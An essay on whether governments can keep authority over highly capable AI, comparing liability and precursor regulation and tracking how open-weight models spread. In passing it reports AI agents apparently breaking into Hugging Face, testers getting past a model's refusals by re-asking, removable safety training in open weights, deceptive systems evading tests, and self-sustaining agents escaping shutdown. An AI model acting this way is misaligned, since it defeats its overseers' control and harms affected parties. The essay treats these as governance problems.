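# Sovereignty, capability and control: whether states can keep authority over highly capable AI systems

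## Authority and capability: what a state must be able to do

The question of state authority over artificial intelligence (AI) is whether governments can make rules for highly capable AI systems and get the people who build and run those systems to obey. Few people dispute that a legislature has the right to pass such rules. They disagree about whether officials could detect a violation, identify who was responsible, and do anything about it. One camp holds that a state which only punishes harm after the fact will lose control as powerful systems spread, so it must monitor, license or confine them before harm occurs. Another holds that the drawbacks of such restrictions outweigh their benefits.

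### The right to make rules and the power to enforce them

Legal authority is a state's recognised right to make binding rules in its territory. Effective control is its practical ability to get people to obey them. Everyday talk of "sovereignty" combines the two, as does the most famous definition of the state. In *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1919) wrote that a state "(successfully) claims the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within its borders. "Legitimate" refers to the state's right to use force, while "successfully" refers to its actual control, which a government can lose while keeping its legal authority.

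Weber thought force was neither the normal nor the only means of a state, and he allowed that private people may use it where the state permits. He also argued that lasting rule needs a loyal staff and control of the material goods that force and administration require. In his account, the modern state developed as monarchs took armies, offices and finances from their private owners.

Some of that equipment is now returning to private hands. In *Eroding Sovereignty in the Age of "War as a Service"*, Barrett-Taylor and Ford describe defence ministries that rent their data systems from technology companies and so depend on the suppliers' willingness to keep them running. They conclude that a state's sovereignty reaches only as far as its service contracts. That seems too strong, since they also accept that data centres are fixed installations under territorial law, and a government could therefore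 seize them. Their milder point, that the ministries depend on their suppliers, still holds. In *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, Srivastava and Bullock (2024) distinguish sovereignty *over* AI, where a state asserts command of the technology, from sovereignty *through* AI, where it uses largely private systems for work such as policing or collecting taxes. A government that wants both has to discipline the firms it relies on.

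Stephen Krasner's *The Hole in the Whole* (2004) gives a finer breakdown than Weber's. International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states. Westphalian sovereignty, which Krasner prefers to call "Vattelian" after the jurist who spelled out the principle, is freedom from outside interference in a state's institutions. Domestic sovereignty covers those institutions and how well they work. A state can have any of these without the others. Failed states keep their recognition while governing badly or hardly at all, and the People's Republic of China governed its territory effectively for two decades while other states withheld recognition. Sierra Leone was the legal equal of any other state in the late 1990s, but according to Krasner its government took in less than a tenth of the revenue of Palo Alto, a Californian city of about 59,000 people.

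Effective control corresponds to the part of Krasner's domestic sovereignty that concerns whether institutions work. A state can have recognition, independence and excellent laws while its parliament does not know what is running in a nearby data centre.

A state can keep its authority without perfect control. Krasner argues in *Abiding Sovereignty* that states could never take control for granted, even in the centuries when everyone understood the rules of sovereignty, and that a loss of control can lead to a crisis of authority. Most states have long lived with smuggling and tax evasion. The question for AI is which losses of control a state could live with in the same way.

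### Four abilities, and how aviation uses them

Control over an activity comes down to four abilities: detecting it, attributing it to someone, compelling that person or firm, and stopping the activity.

States can do all four in civil aviation. Radar and transponders let controllers detect a flight. Registration marks, which the Chicago Convention of 1944 requires on aircraft that fly between countries, identify the aircraft's owner. The regulator can then fine the airline or suspend a pilot's licence, and the airline will usually comply because it has offices and assets that the state can reach. If that fails, the authorities can ground the aircraft. In March 2019, after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had crashed within five months, regulators around the world grounded the type within days.

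Much of this success comes from the nature of airliners rather than the quality of legal drafting. Airliners are large and expensive, they need runways, and a handful of firms make them. Small drones have none of these properties. In December 2018, London's Gatwick Airport closed its runway for more than a day after reports of drones, which disrupted about 1,000 flights. Flying a drone there was already a crime, but the police never identified a culprit, and some people came to doubt that there had been a drone at all. Britain's legal authority over the airspace had not changed, but it had nobody to compel because detection and attribution had failed.

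The New Atlantis essay *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State* argues that if small groups acquire the means to carry out attacks like two from June 2025, some states will keep "a legal form that no longer serves its purported political function". Ukraine hid drones in cargo trucks and struck bombers deep inside Russia, and Israel launched drones from within Iran against the country's air defences. Both operations used AI to pick out targets. These examples give the conclusion only limited support, since both attackers were states with first-rate intelligence services. But the essay is right to focus on how much equipment and organisation it takes to defy a government.

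### What the technology consists of

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train a model by running vast numbers of examples through a program and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until the outputs improve. Those numbers are the model's weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Inference is running the trained model, for example to answer a question or write code. Compute is the amount of calculation that training or inference takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

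Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, while customers of a closed model send requests to the developer's servers without receiving the weights. An AI agent is a system that takes actions through software tools over many steps with little human direction. For instance, an agent given a bug report might search the code, edit it, run the tests and try again if they fail.

Training and inference offer a state two different places to intervene. Training a frontier model gathers many thousands of specialised chips in a few large buildings, usually for weeks or months. Inference can happen in small pieces wherever there is enough hardware. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, observe that a state can assert control at either stage or at both. They add that developers go on updating a model after its release, so whatever a government knew about it on the first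 day goes stale. (Their own subject, "sovereign AI", is mostly about a country's independence from foreign chips, data and models. In Krasner's scheme that sits closer to freedom from outside interference than to effective control at home.)

### What systems could do in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, summarizes what agents can do with a measure it calls the time horizon. It pays skilled people to complete a set of software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to show how the agent's success rate changes with the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent's fitted success rate is 50%. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours.

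That number measures how hard a task is for people, not how long a model can work alone. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, which are also tidier than most real work because they are self-contained and have success criteria that a program can check. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar. At 80% success, the same model's horizon was about 4 hours, according to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons for 26 AIs and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten.

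Figures from real work are lower but also rising. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's estimate that its agents completed 46% of research assignments of two to four hours without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Naam, using OpenAI's data with his own adjustment, estimates that its agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks 16 minutes long.

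METR published its newest measurements on November 20, 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially but that models are weak at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

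In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level, which is above "High" in the company's own safety framework, according to its post *Path to Astra*. OpenAI's launch page for Astra also shows the model operating a computer for game development, electrical engineering and office work. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, Astra had the top score on ShellBench, a test of everyday errands, but succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks. Across all the models in that test, 15.7% of attempts broke at least one safety requirement.

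This unreliability should reassure a government less than it reassures the competitors of a firm that uses AI agents. A firm that hands its payroll to an agent needs it to succeed nearly every time. Someone attacking a network can try again, so an agent that succeeds half the time is enough, although each failure gives the defenders a chance to notice the attack. An agent that fails at a task can also do damage that nobody intended.

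### Three ways to operate without restriction

People who warn of AI systems "operating without restriction" may have any of three situations in mind, and each strains a different ability.

When a developer releases model weights that anyone can copy, the state can detect the release because the developer announces it. The state also knows who the developer is and can fine it, and a court can order it to take the file down. But the state has lost the ability to stop people from using the model, because copies on other people's machines go on working.

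Development inside a company that no authority inspects poses almost the reverse problem. A state with the right powers could shut the project down immediately, but officials may not know it exists. The nearest thing to an inspection in 2026 shows how much a company can do out of public view. METR spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and reported on November 5 that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, notes that the data covered three internal models better than any the public had seen. However, METR was there by invitation, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. The company's reason was that the details might speed up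 other developers. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible. The company's reason may well be sincere, but it is an argument only against publication, and an official inspector under a duty of secrecy could have read all the evidence.

AI agents that act on networks without effective supervision make attribution hard, because they can work through rented servers and other people's accounts, many steps away from whoever started them. Even the operator may be slow to notice. OpenAI found only on July 20, 2026 that its own agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the week before. With good logs, investigators could establish which program did what, but not who should answer for it. Barrett-Taylor and Ford raise the same question about a faulty target list generated by an AI system, where the blame might lie with the government that used the list, the company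 that sold the system or the firm whose servers ran it. Some person or organization has to be answerable, because a court cannot fine or imprison a program.

Compulsion weakens for other reasons. The firm may be abroad, or the government may need its services too badly to risk a quarrel.

### Rules that apply before harm and after it

An outcome rule forbids or penalises a harmful result and applies only once the harm occurs. Homicide law, for example, applies after someone has died, and relies on the police to identify the killer and the courts to punish them. Most law that covers AI misuse, such as the law against breaking into computers, works this way. The central dispute is whether such law is enough for powerful AI.

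A precursor rule forbids or limits a measurable step that precedes the harm. The standard example is a ban on holding more than a set quantity of plutonium, which an inspector can weigh before anyone has been hurt. For AI, the usual candidate is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training has used more than $10^{25}$ operations. Compute is a less reliable sign of danger than plutonium, because two models with the same training compute can differ a good deal in what they can do.

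Under licensing, an activity may not begin until an authority has approved it. An airline, for example, cannot carry passengers until the regulator has certified it. This moves some of the work of detection onto applicants, who must supply the evidence. The authority still needs a way to find operators who never apply.

Monitoring is the continuing collection of information about chips, training runs, models or their use, for detection and attribution. Containment means keeping model weights and running systems within boundaries set by their operator or the law, so that they can still be stopped. Verification is the set of checks that let one state confirm that another is keeping an agreement. It matters more between states than its counterparts do within one, because the monopoly of force that Weber described ends at the border. In Krasner's view, a clear body of international law can develop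 only where the parties able to break a rule believe they would be worse off for doing so. A government can believe that about an AI agreement only if it expects the other side to catch it cheating.

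## Whether laws that forbid only outcomes can secure control

A law that forbids only outcomes works when a removal van backs into a shop window, because five conditions hold. People can survive and repair the harm, since the shopkeeper can replace the glass. Someone can trace whoever caused it, using the van's number plate. That party can pay the penalty, through its insurer. The threat of the penalty makes others careful, since the prospect of a higher premium gives a firm a reason to train its drivers. Finally, society can tolerate the courts' mistakes, since somebody loses a few thousand pounds if the court blames the wrong driver.

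The argument against relying on outcome rules for powerful AI is that these conditions fail in a catastrophe, though which ones fail depends on the harm. After a cyberattack that cost $100 billion, a country would still have courts and could repair most of the damage, but the police might never find the attacker, who could not pay for it anyway. No award of damages could bring back the people killed by an engineered pandemic. Human extinction would leave no courts, so the failure of the first condition is enough to make the argument for that harm. For smaller harms, the argument has to rest largely on failures of tracing, payment and deterrence, which can be partial or complete.

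Deterrence depends on tracing harm to the person who caused it. Daniel Nagin's 2013 review of research on criminal deterrence found much more consistent evidence that people respond to the likelihood of getting caught than to the severity of the sentence. Heavier penalties would therefore do little to deter someone who runs an open-weight model on a private machine and expects to stay anonymous. Some people also want to cause harm and are willing to be punished for it.

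Several conditions failed together in the case of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect. In June 1994 its members released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, an attack that eventually killed eight people. Murder was already a crime, but the police spent months suspecting a local man whose wife was among the victims, and the sect stayed free. In March 1995 it released sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. The following month, Japan passed a law against making or possessing sarin. It added this precursor rule after the outcome rule had failed, and it could withstand that failure because the sect's sarin was impure and the death toll was small.

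The condition about mistakes gets less attention. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, knowing that some guilty people will go free as a result. Society accepts this because each wrongful acquittal does limited damage. The tradeoff seems much harder to justify if a single missed case could kill millions.

### Defining a ban by its outcome

Katalina Hernandez, a corporate lawyer who has worked for multinational technology companies, makes the argument in legal terms in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025). She criticises a set of proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Some campaigners define AGI for this purpose as any AI that could lead to human extinction. She argues that such a rule cannot apply in time, because extinction "leaves no survivors to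 enforce it".

That is true of a rule against causing extinction, but the proposals she describes are worded differently. A ban on AI that *could* lead to extinction applies, on paper, before anyone dies. But a prosecutor would have no way to prove the case, because no agreed test separates a system that could cause extinction from one that could not. The problem is lack of evidence more than bad timing. Her remedy addresses this, since she wants the law to name measurable features that a court can check in advance.

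She points to laws that already work this way. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a company can be fined for poor security even if nobody has stolen any data. US export controls penalise the unlicensed supply of restricted software whatever the supplier intended. Her third example, European product liability, fits less well because it is an outcome rule that does not require fault. A manufacturer is liable for a defective product however careful it was, but only once the defect has hurt someone.

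Hernandez also doubts that fines would stop anyone. She expects an AGI ban to follow the EU's AI Act, which prohibits the sale or use of certain systems, such as those for social scoring, but lets companies build them internally, and which punishes violations mainly with fines. She thinks companies would treat the fines as a cost of business and find ways around the definitions, as multinationals do with tax law. She guesses that tax avoiders get away with about 80% of what the law tries to prevent, and says that an AGI ban that is "80% avoided" would be unacceptable. Under the AI Act, a prohibited practice can cost a company up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, but a company that expected AGI to earn it trillions might be willing to pay that.

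Her model is nuclear law, whose treaties she says succeeded because they banned concrete precursors: test explosions of any yield, 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and delivery systems that carry 500 kg over 300 km. The figures are real, but she misdescribes what most of them do. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses the 8 kg and 25 kg figures to plan inspections, because they are roughly what a state would need for one bomb. A country without nuclear weapons may hold far more plutonium if it accounts for it to the inspectors, and Japan holds tonnes. The missile figures come from an informal arrangement among exporting countries, which restricts sales rather than possession. The treaty that bans all test explosions has never come into force.

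The IAEA's safeguards are closer to an alarm than a ban. If 8 kg of separated plutonium goes missing, the agency aims to find out within about a month, before anyone could turn it into a weapon, and its inspectors do not need to work out what the government intends. This still supports the case for controlling precursors, but it also shows that the 8 kg threshold is useful only because inspectors can enter the building and measure what is there.

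For AI, Hernandez suggests thresholds for autonomous replication, scalable resource acquisition and systematic deception, though only as illustrations. All three are harder to measure than plutonium, and a system that could deceive its testers might go undetected by a test for deception. Training compute is much easier to measure, but she fears that policymakers will settle for a compute cap and that companies will then build dangerous systems that stay under it. She does not resolve this trade-off between how easily a threshold can be measured and how well it tracks danger.

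One reply is that the law does not need such precision. TsviBT, a writer whom Hernandez quotes, asks whether fuzzy definitions are a problem when courts use them all the time. Whether a killing counts as murder can depend on what the killer believed, which nobody can observe. Hernandez answers that society can absorb a mistaken murder verdict, and that the threat of prison gives people a reason to avoid even borderline conduct. Those points concern errors and penalties, so they do not refute TsviBT's point about definitions.

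A vague law can also apply before any harm occurs. Many countries punish attempt and conspiracy, and in Britain the maximum sentence for preparing a terrorist act is life imprisonment. A law that threatened prison for knowingly trying to build AGI would also be vague, but it would probably deter most researchers, who want respectable careers and like to publish. It would have much less effect on a foreign government's laboratory.

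A precise rule can still restrict the wrong thing, as commenters on the post pointed out. The US assault weapons ban of 1994 listed specific models and features and capped new magazines at ten rounds. One commenter argues that much of the list concerned how military a rifle looked, while more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. The commenter thinks the magazine limit at least made sense, on the theory that people can sometimes stop a gunman while he reloads. If that is right, the restrictions on appearance were pointless, but the magazine limit had a chance of working because it affected how the killing happens. An AI threshold likewise has to limit something that the harm depends on.

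(Another commenter objected that most proposals for an AGI ban already rely on training compute or numbers of chips. Hernandez conceded that her claim had been too broad and that she had campaigners in mind.)

### Why a firm may refuse a precaution worth taking

The complaint about fines has an older and more exact version in the economics of accidents. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) studied people and firms that cannot pay for all the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 accident the same as a $30,000 one, because $30,000 is the most they can lose.

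The same reasoning applies to an AI developer. Let $x$ be what the developer spends on care, $p(x)$ the chance of an accident given that spending, $h$ the harm, and $w$ the developer's assets. Society would like to minimise the combined cost of care and harm, $x + p(x) \cdot h$. A firm that has to pay for any harm it causes, but cannot pay more than it owns, minimises this instead:

$$x + p(x) \cdot \min(h, w)$$

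A precaution can save a firm much less than it saves society. In an example with invented numbers, a firm worth $1 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. Spending $10 million a year on precautions would cut that chance to 0.5%, which would save society $500 million a year in expectation. But the firm can lose only the $1 billion it is worth, so the precautions would save it only $5 million a year in expectation, and it declines to spend the $10 million.

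The type of liability also matters. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law required. Shavell found that negligence gives poorer firms a stronger incentive, because due care removes their liability instead of just making an accident less likely. If courts would accept the $10 million as due care, the expected yearly costs in the example are as follows.

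| Who bears the cost | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $1,000 million | $510 million |
| The firm, under strict liability | $10 million | $15 million |
| The firm, under negligence | $10 million | $10 million |

Under negligence, a firm with slightly more than $1 billion in assets would take the precaution. Under strict liability, it would need more than $2 billion. But a negligence rule requires a court to determine what due care was, which is hard for frontier models because their own developers disagree about which safeguards are enough.

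Microsoft could pay $100 billion, so this example does not apply to it. For the largest developers, the harm would have to reach trillions of dollars before their limited assets mattered much. But market value is a poor guide to what victims could collect, because the shares of a company whose model had just caused a disaster would presumably collapse.

Strict liability also depends on victims suing. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, multiplied the expected penalty by the chance of a lawsuit. If only half of such disasters led to a lawsuit, the firm in the example would need $4 billion, not $2 billion, before strict liability gave it enough incentive to take care. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, separate defendants who cannot be caught from those who cannot pay, whom earlier writers had grouped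 together. A stranger running an open-weight model might be impossible to find even if they could pay, and an easily found start-up might not have the money. The legal scholar Noam Kolt adds that developers have little incentive to guard against harms that spread across a whole society, such as damage to political institutions, because they do not bear the cost.

Regulation is not necessarily better than liability. In the 1983 model, the regulator cannot tell how much harm each firm might do, so it sets one standard to suit the average. That standard makes the safer firms spend too much on care and lets the more dangerous ones spend too little. Liability at least lets each firm act on what it knows about its own risks.

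Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether those who cause harm can pay for it, whether they would be sued, and what each system costs to run. For frontier AI, the first factor favours liability, because developers have studied their unreleased models and officials mostly have not. Running costs probably favour it too, since courts get involved only after an accident. The other two factors favour regulation, because developers might be unable to pay or might never be sued, and the risk that they cannot pay rises with the size of the possible harm.

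### What changes when many people hold the same capability

Shavell's formula describes one firm at a time. Suppose instead that $N$ people or groups each hold an AI system capable of causing a catastrophe, and that each has a probability $q$ of causing one in a given year. If they act independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is

$$1 - (1 - q)^N$$

With $q$ at 0.1%, ten holders produce a yearly risk of about 1%, and a thousand holders produce about 63%. If the threat of punishment halved $q$, the risk with a thousand holders would still be about 39%. Deterrence would have to cut $q$ a hundredfold to bring that risk down to 1%, which is far more than anyone has reason to expect from heavier sentences. Cutting the number of holders from a thousand to ten would have the same effect, and licensing and containment both aim to limit the number of holders.

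This result depends heavily on the assumption that the risks are independent. If all thousand holders run the same model, and the danger is a flaw that appears either everywhere at once or never, then they share a single risk of 0.1%. This may describe some accidents, but probably not deliberate misuse by strangers.

The formula also gives every holder the same $q$, although a few holders probably pose most of the danger. If ten of the thousand each had a 10% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe and the other 990 had none, the total yearly risk would be about 65%, and deterring the 990 would not reduce it. The biggest weakness is that nobody knows $q$ for any AI system. Its value should already account for attempts that defenders stop, and it could be a thousand times smaller than in this example.

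The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a similar worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines a world where physics makes it possible for anyone to make a nuclear bomb from everyday materials.

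Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, some capability will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot police their people closely enough to prevent very rare crimes, no institution can reliably solve problems between states, and human motives vary so much that at least a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. A law that forbids only outcomes cannot deter those few. Bostrom's possible remedies include surveillance of everybody, which he admits could support tyranny. He claims that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, but does not claim to have proved it.

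Whether AI could be a black ball depends partly on what it takes to build. A commenter on Hernandez's post argues that if superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, needs ten or a thousand times the compute of current training runs, states can control the data centres, but if it mainly needs a better algorithm, it will spread. As evidence of how it might spread, the commenter says that about four months after OpenAI announced its first model with step-by-step reasoning, university researchers could add such reasoning to an existing model for under $5,000. The example shows how quickly a method can spread, but it does not show that the whole system was cheap to build, because someone else had already trained the underlying model.

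### Whether liability can be repaired

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thinks liability can do much more than it does now. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes strict liability for unusually dangerous AI work, compulsory insurance, and punitive damages for near misses. If a model caused a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for that risk. The developer would then pay for the risk before an actual catastrophe, after which it or the courts might no longer exist.

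This could change the decision of the $1 billion firm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the firm has a 20% yearly chance of a near miss, and that the $10 million precaution halves it. Suppose also that each near miss brings a punitive award of $50 million, which the firm could pay, though it could never pay $100 billion. The precaution would then save the firm another $5 million a year, bringing the total saving up to the cost, and any larger award would make the precaution worth taking.

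The proposal works only if near misses come before the catastrophe and courts recognise them. A judge would have to estimate how close the catastrophe had been, which requires knowledge that regulators often lack. In the United States, the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, so an award of $50 million for a near miss that did $1 million of damage would probably be unconstitutional. Damages would also not deter the few people in Bostrom's argument who want the catastrophe.

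Compulsory insurance can make a company less careful, as Shavell shows with a hypothetical electric utility that has $200 million and must carry a $1 billion policy on its nuclear plant. If the insurer can see how well the utility trains its operators, it will set the premium accordingly, and the utility will train them properly. If the insurer cannot see this, the utility may skip training and inspections that, without insurance, it would have paid for to protect its own $200 million. Shavell (2004) reaches the same conclusion in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*. An AI insurer would therefore need access to training records, internal tests and security arrangements, which is much of what a government inspector would ask for.

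The insurer would also have to charge a great deal. A fair premium for the $1 billion firm would be $1 billion a year without the precaution and $500 million with it, and the firm could not keep paying either unless its work was extremely profitable. That may be the right result, because in Shavell's model a firm should not carry on an activity that is worth less than the cost of the care it requires plus the remaining expected harm, here $510 million a year. But a duty to buy insurance this expensive is a form of licensing, with insurance companies deciding who may train a model.

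Insurers might also refuse to cover the whole amount. American nuclear operators must carry insurance and pay into a shared pool, but the scheme covers only about $16 billion per accident. The operators also need a government licence.

Shavell considers other remedies. A state could require a minimum level of assets, though that would shut out some small firms that could pay for the harm they would cause on average. It could make a richer party liable, such as a parent company, which helps if that party controls what the firm does. It could also imprison the people responsible, which can deter even those with no money to lose but is expensive for the state.

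### Whether the state weakens along with the law

In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025), a legal theorist at the University of Hong Kong, goes further and argues that autonomous AI will weaken the sovereign as well as the law, so that even the strictest regime will fail to hold such AI to account.

The term "a-legality" comes from the legal philosopher Hans Lindahl, who uses it for conduct that a legal order cannot classify as legal or illegal. Veitch contrasts it with the copying of text and images from the internet to train AI, where companies and copyright holders disagree about whether the copying is lawful and a court can decide. An autonomous agent is different, in his view, because it is not a legal person, has no intentions for a court to examine, and does not respond to threats. He compares applying the law to it with reading a criminal statute to a horse. Authoritarian governments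 would do no better, because their police cannot frighten an agent into confessing or count on its loyalty. Meanwhile, governments of every kind are building these systems into their basic functions.

The comparison with a horse counts against his argument. Courts control horses without reasoning with them. They hold the owner liable, and if the animal is dangerous, an official can shoot it. Admiralty courts seize ships to satisfy debts, even though a ship has no intentions. Nobody can punish a program, but stopping one only requires access to the machines that run it. When an agent breaks into a computer network, the act is easy to classify, and the difficulty lies in attributing it.

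Veitch's case is stronger for agents that run through blockchains, which are shared records that no single company controls. Drawing on work by Botao Hu and colleagues, he describes agents that can hold money and pay for their own computing. If such an agent lost all connection to its maker and kept moving between servers in different countries, a state might find no owner and no way to shut it down. However, Veitch gives no example of a government that has failed to control such an agent, and each server still has an owner.

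If his claim were right, it would also undermine the case for precursor rules, because licences and inspections would fail along with liability once autonomous AI had spread. Capitalist countries have licensed and inspected nuclear reactors since the 1950s while keeping property and individual legal personality. That makes it hard to believe his suggestion that a legal system able to protect people from AI would have to give up such foundations of modern capitalist law.

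### The version that survives

Laws that forbid only outcomes still suit much of the fraud and damage involving AI, where the victims recover and someone solvent is responsible, so it is wrong to say that they cannot control powerful AI at all. But when nobody could repair the harm or pay for it, or when the people able to cause it are too numerous or too well hidden for threats to reach them all, a state that relies only on these laws accepts a risk that it could reduce only by acting earlier. Nobody has measured the quantities that determine how large that risk is. This argument also leaves open which precursor the state should regulate and whether its officials could detect a violation.

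The state still has reason to keep outcome rules, because Shavell found that regulation and liability together usually work better than either alone. The regulator can set a lower standard than it otherwise would, since the firms that could do the most harm will exceed it to avoid paying damages. But if the threat of damages is so weak that no firm does more than the regulator demands, liability adds nothing, and the standard has to be as strict as it would be without liability. A large developer that might cause a $1 billion accident still has plenty to lose in court, but a start-up whose model might cause $1 trillion of harm does not, so the state has to rely almost entirely on regulation to make the start-up take precautions.

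## How capable AI spreads beyond a state's reach

Restricting a precursor works only while the precursor is hard to get. Plutonium is hard to get because making it takes a reactor and a plant to separate it from the spent fuel. The nearest equivalent for AI is training hardware. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train, but that a single cluster of only a few chips can then run it. To control the running of models as well as their training, officials would therefore have to watch any office with a rack of AI chips.

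Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that favours halting frontier AI development, lists 15 developments, or "pathways", that could leave governments unable to impose a halt if they came to want one. He considers four reversible: tampering with chip monitoring, the political influence of AI companies, governments that refuse inspections, and governments that will not enforce an agreement. He rates six as difficult to reverse, including the spread of chips, and five as almost impossible. These five all involve things that people can copy: better training methods, new kinds of AI that need far less compute, and dangerous models that someone has built, released or made able to run on their own.

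The ratings are Barnett's own judgement and use a strict standard. He calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause a catastrophe, if it could help to build a model that would, or if someone could modify it to do either. He accepts that his measures would be less useful to a government that tolerates more risk. Such a government also loses less than his ratings suggest when a few copies of a model get out.

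### Publishing the weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the developer's government can no longer stop people from using the model. It can't track them either, because someone who runs a model on their own machine sends nothing to the developer. Other governments may never have been able to compel the developer. Moonshot AI and Z.ai, which make some of the leading open-weight models, are both in Beijing, so a British minister who wanted to prevent a release would have to persuade the Chinese government.

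The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* why developers permanently lose control over how a model is used once they release its weights. Developers of closed models can monitor requests, block some of them and ban users only because they control access. An open-weight developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but users who have the weights can often undo that training easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers just asked again a few times. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI got no refusals from Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its harmful cyber and biology tasks.

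Many people want open-weight models because outsiders lose control over them. AISI notes that users can keep their data private and that no supplier can change or withdraw the model. The models also benefit defenders. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face used them to fight off the OpenAI agents that attacked it in July 2026.

Hardware still limits who can use the largest open models. The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 come to about 1.56 TB, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, and running it takes at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, describes the model as open but says most people who have it can't run it. The best open model that fits on one chip scored 23 points below the leading model on the index Mozilla used. Many users of the largest models will therefore rent chips from companies that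 have customer records and a physical address. This gives the state back some ability to identify users and compel compliance, at least until smaller models can do the same work.

### How long the lead lasts

Open-weight models trail closed ones by only months, which is too short a lag for a government to rely on controlling a few companies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured the lag for each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. It took the best open-weight model available that day and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or six if the open-weight model had to have a strictly higher score.

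Estimates of the lag in hacking are similar or slightly longer. AISI found in mid-2026 that the leading open-weight models trailed by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 is 6 to 7 months behind.

It is hard to tell whether the overall gap is closing. Epoch AI's figure of four months is up from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured individual releases against a different index. By that measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model on that index, was 175 days behind on December 1.

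These figures probably understate the gap. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with secret questions, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public tests. Companies also keep some of their best models private, so the frontier is ahead of anything a customer can buy. AISI mentions a smaller bias that overstates the gap, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models.

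AISI's comparison measures the past lag, and it covers the most capable closed models only up to February 2026. In April, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and the institute does not claim to know how soon an open-weight model will match them. A later test suggests that the wait may be short. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian account of a WIRED story, reports that the testing company Vals had models try to break into two simulated corporate networks. An OpenAI model available only to approved users met about 81% of the objectives, and a DeepSeek model that anyone can download met 73%. The gap was wider on the harder network, where OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with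 DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

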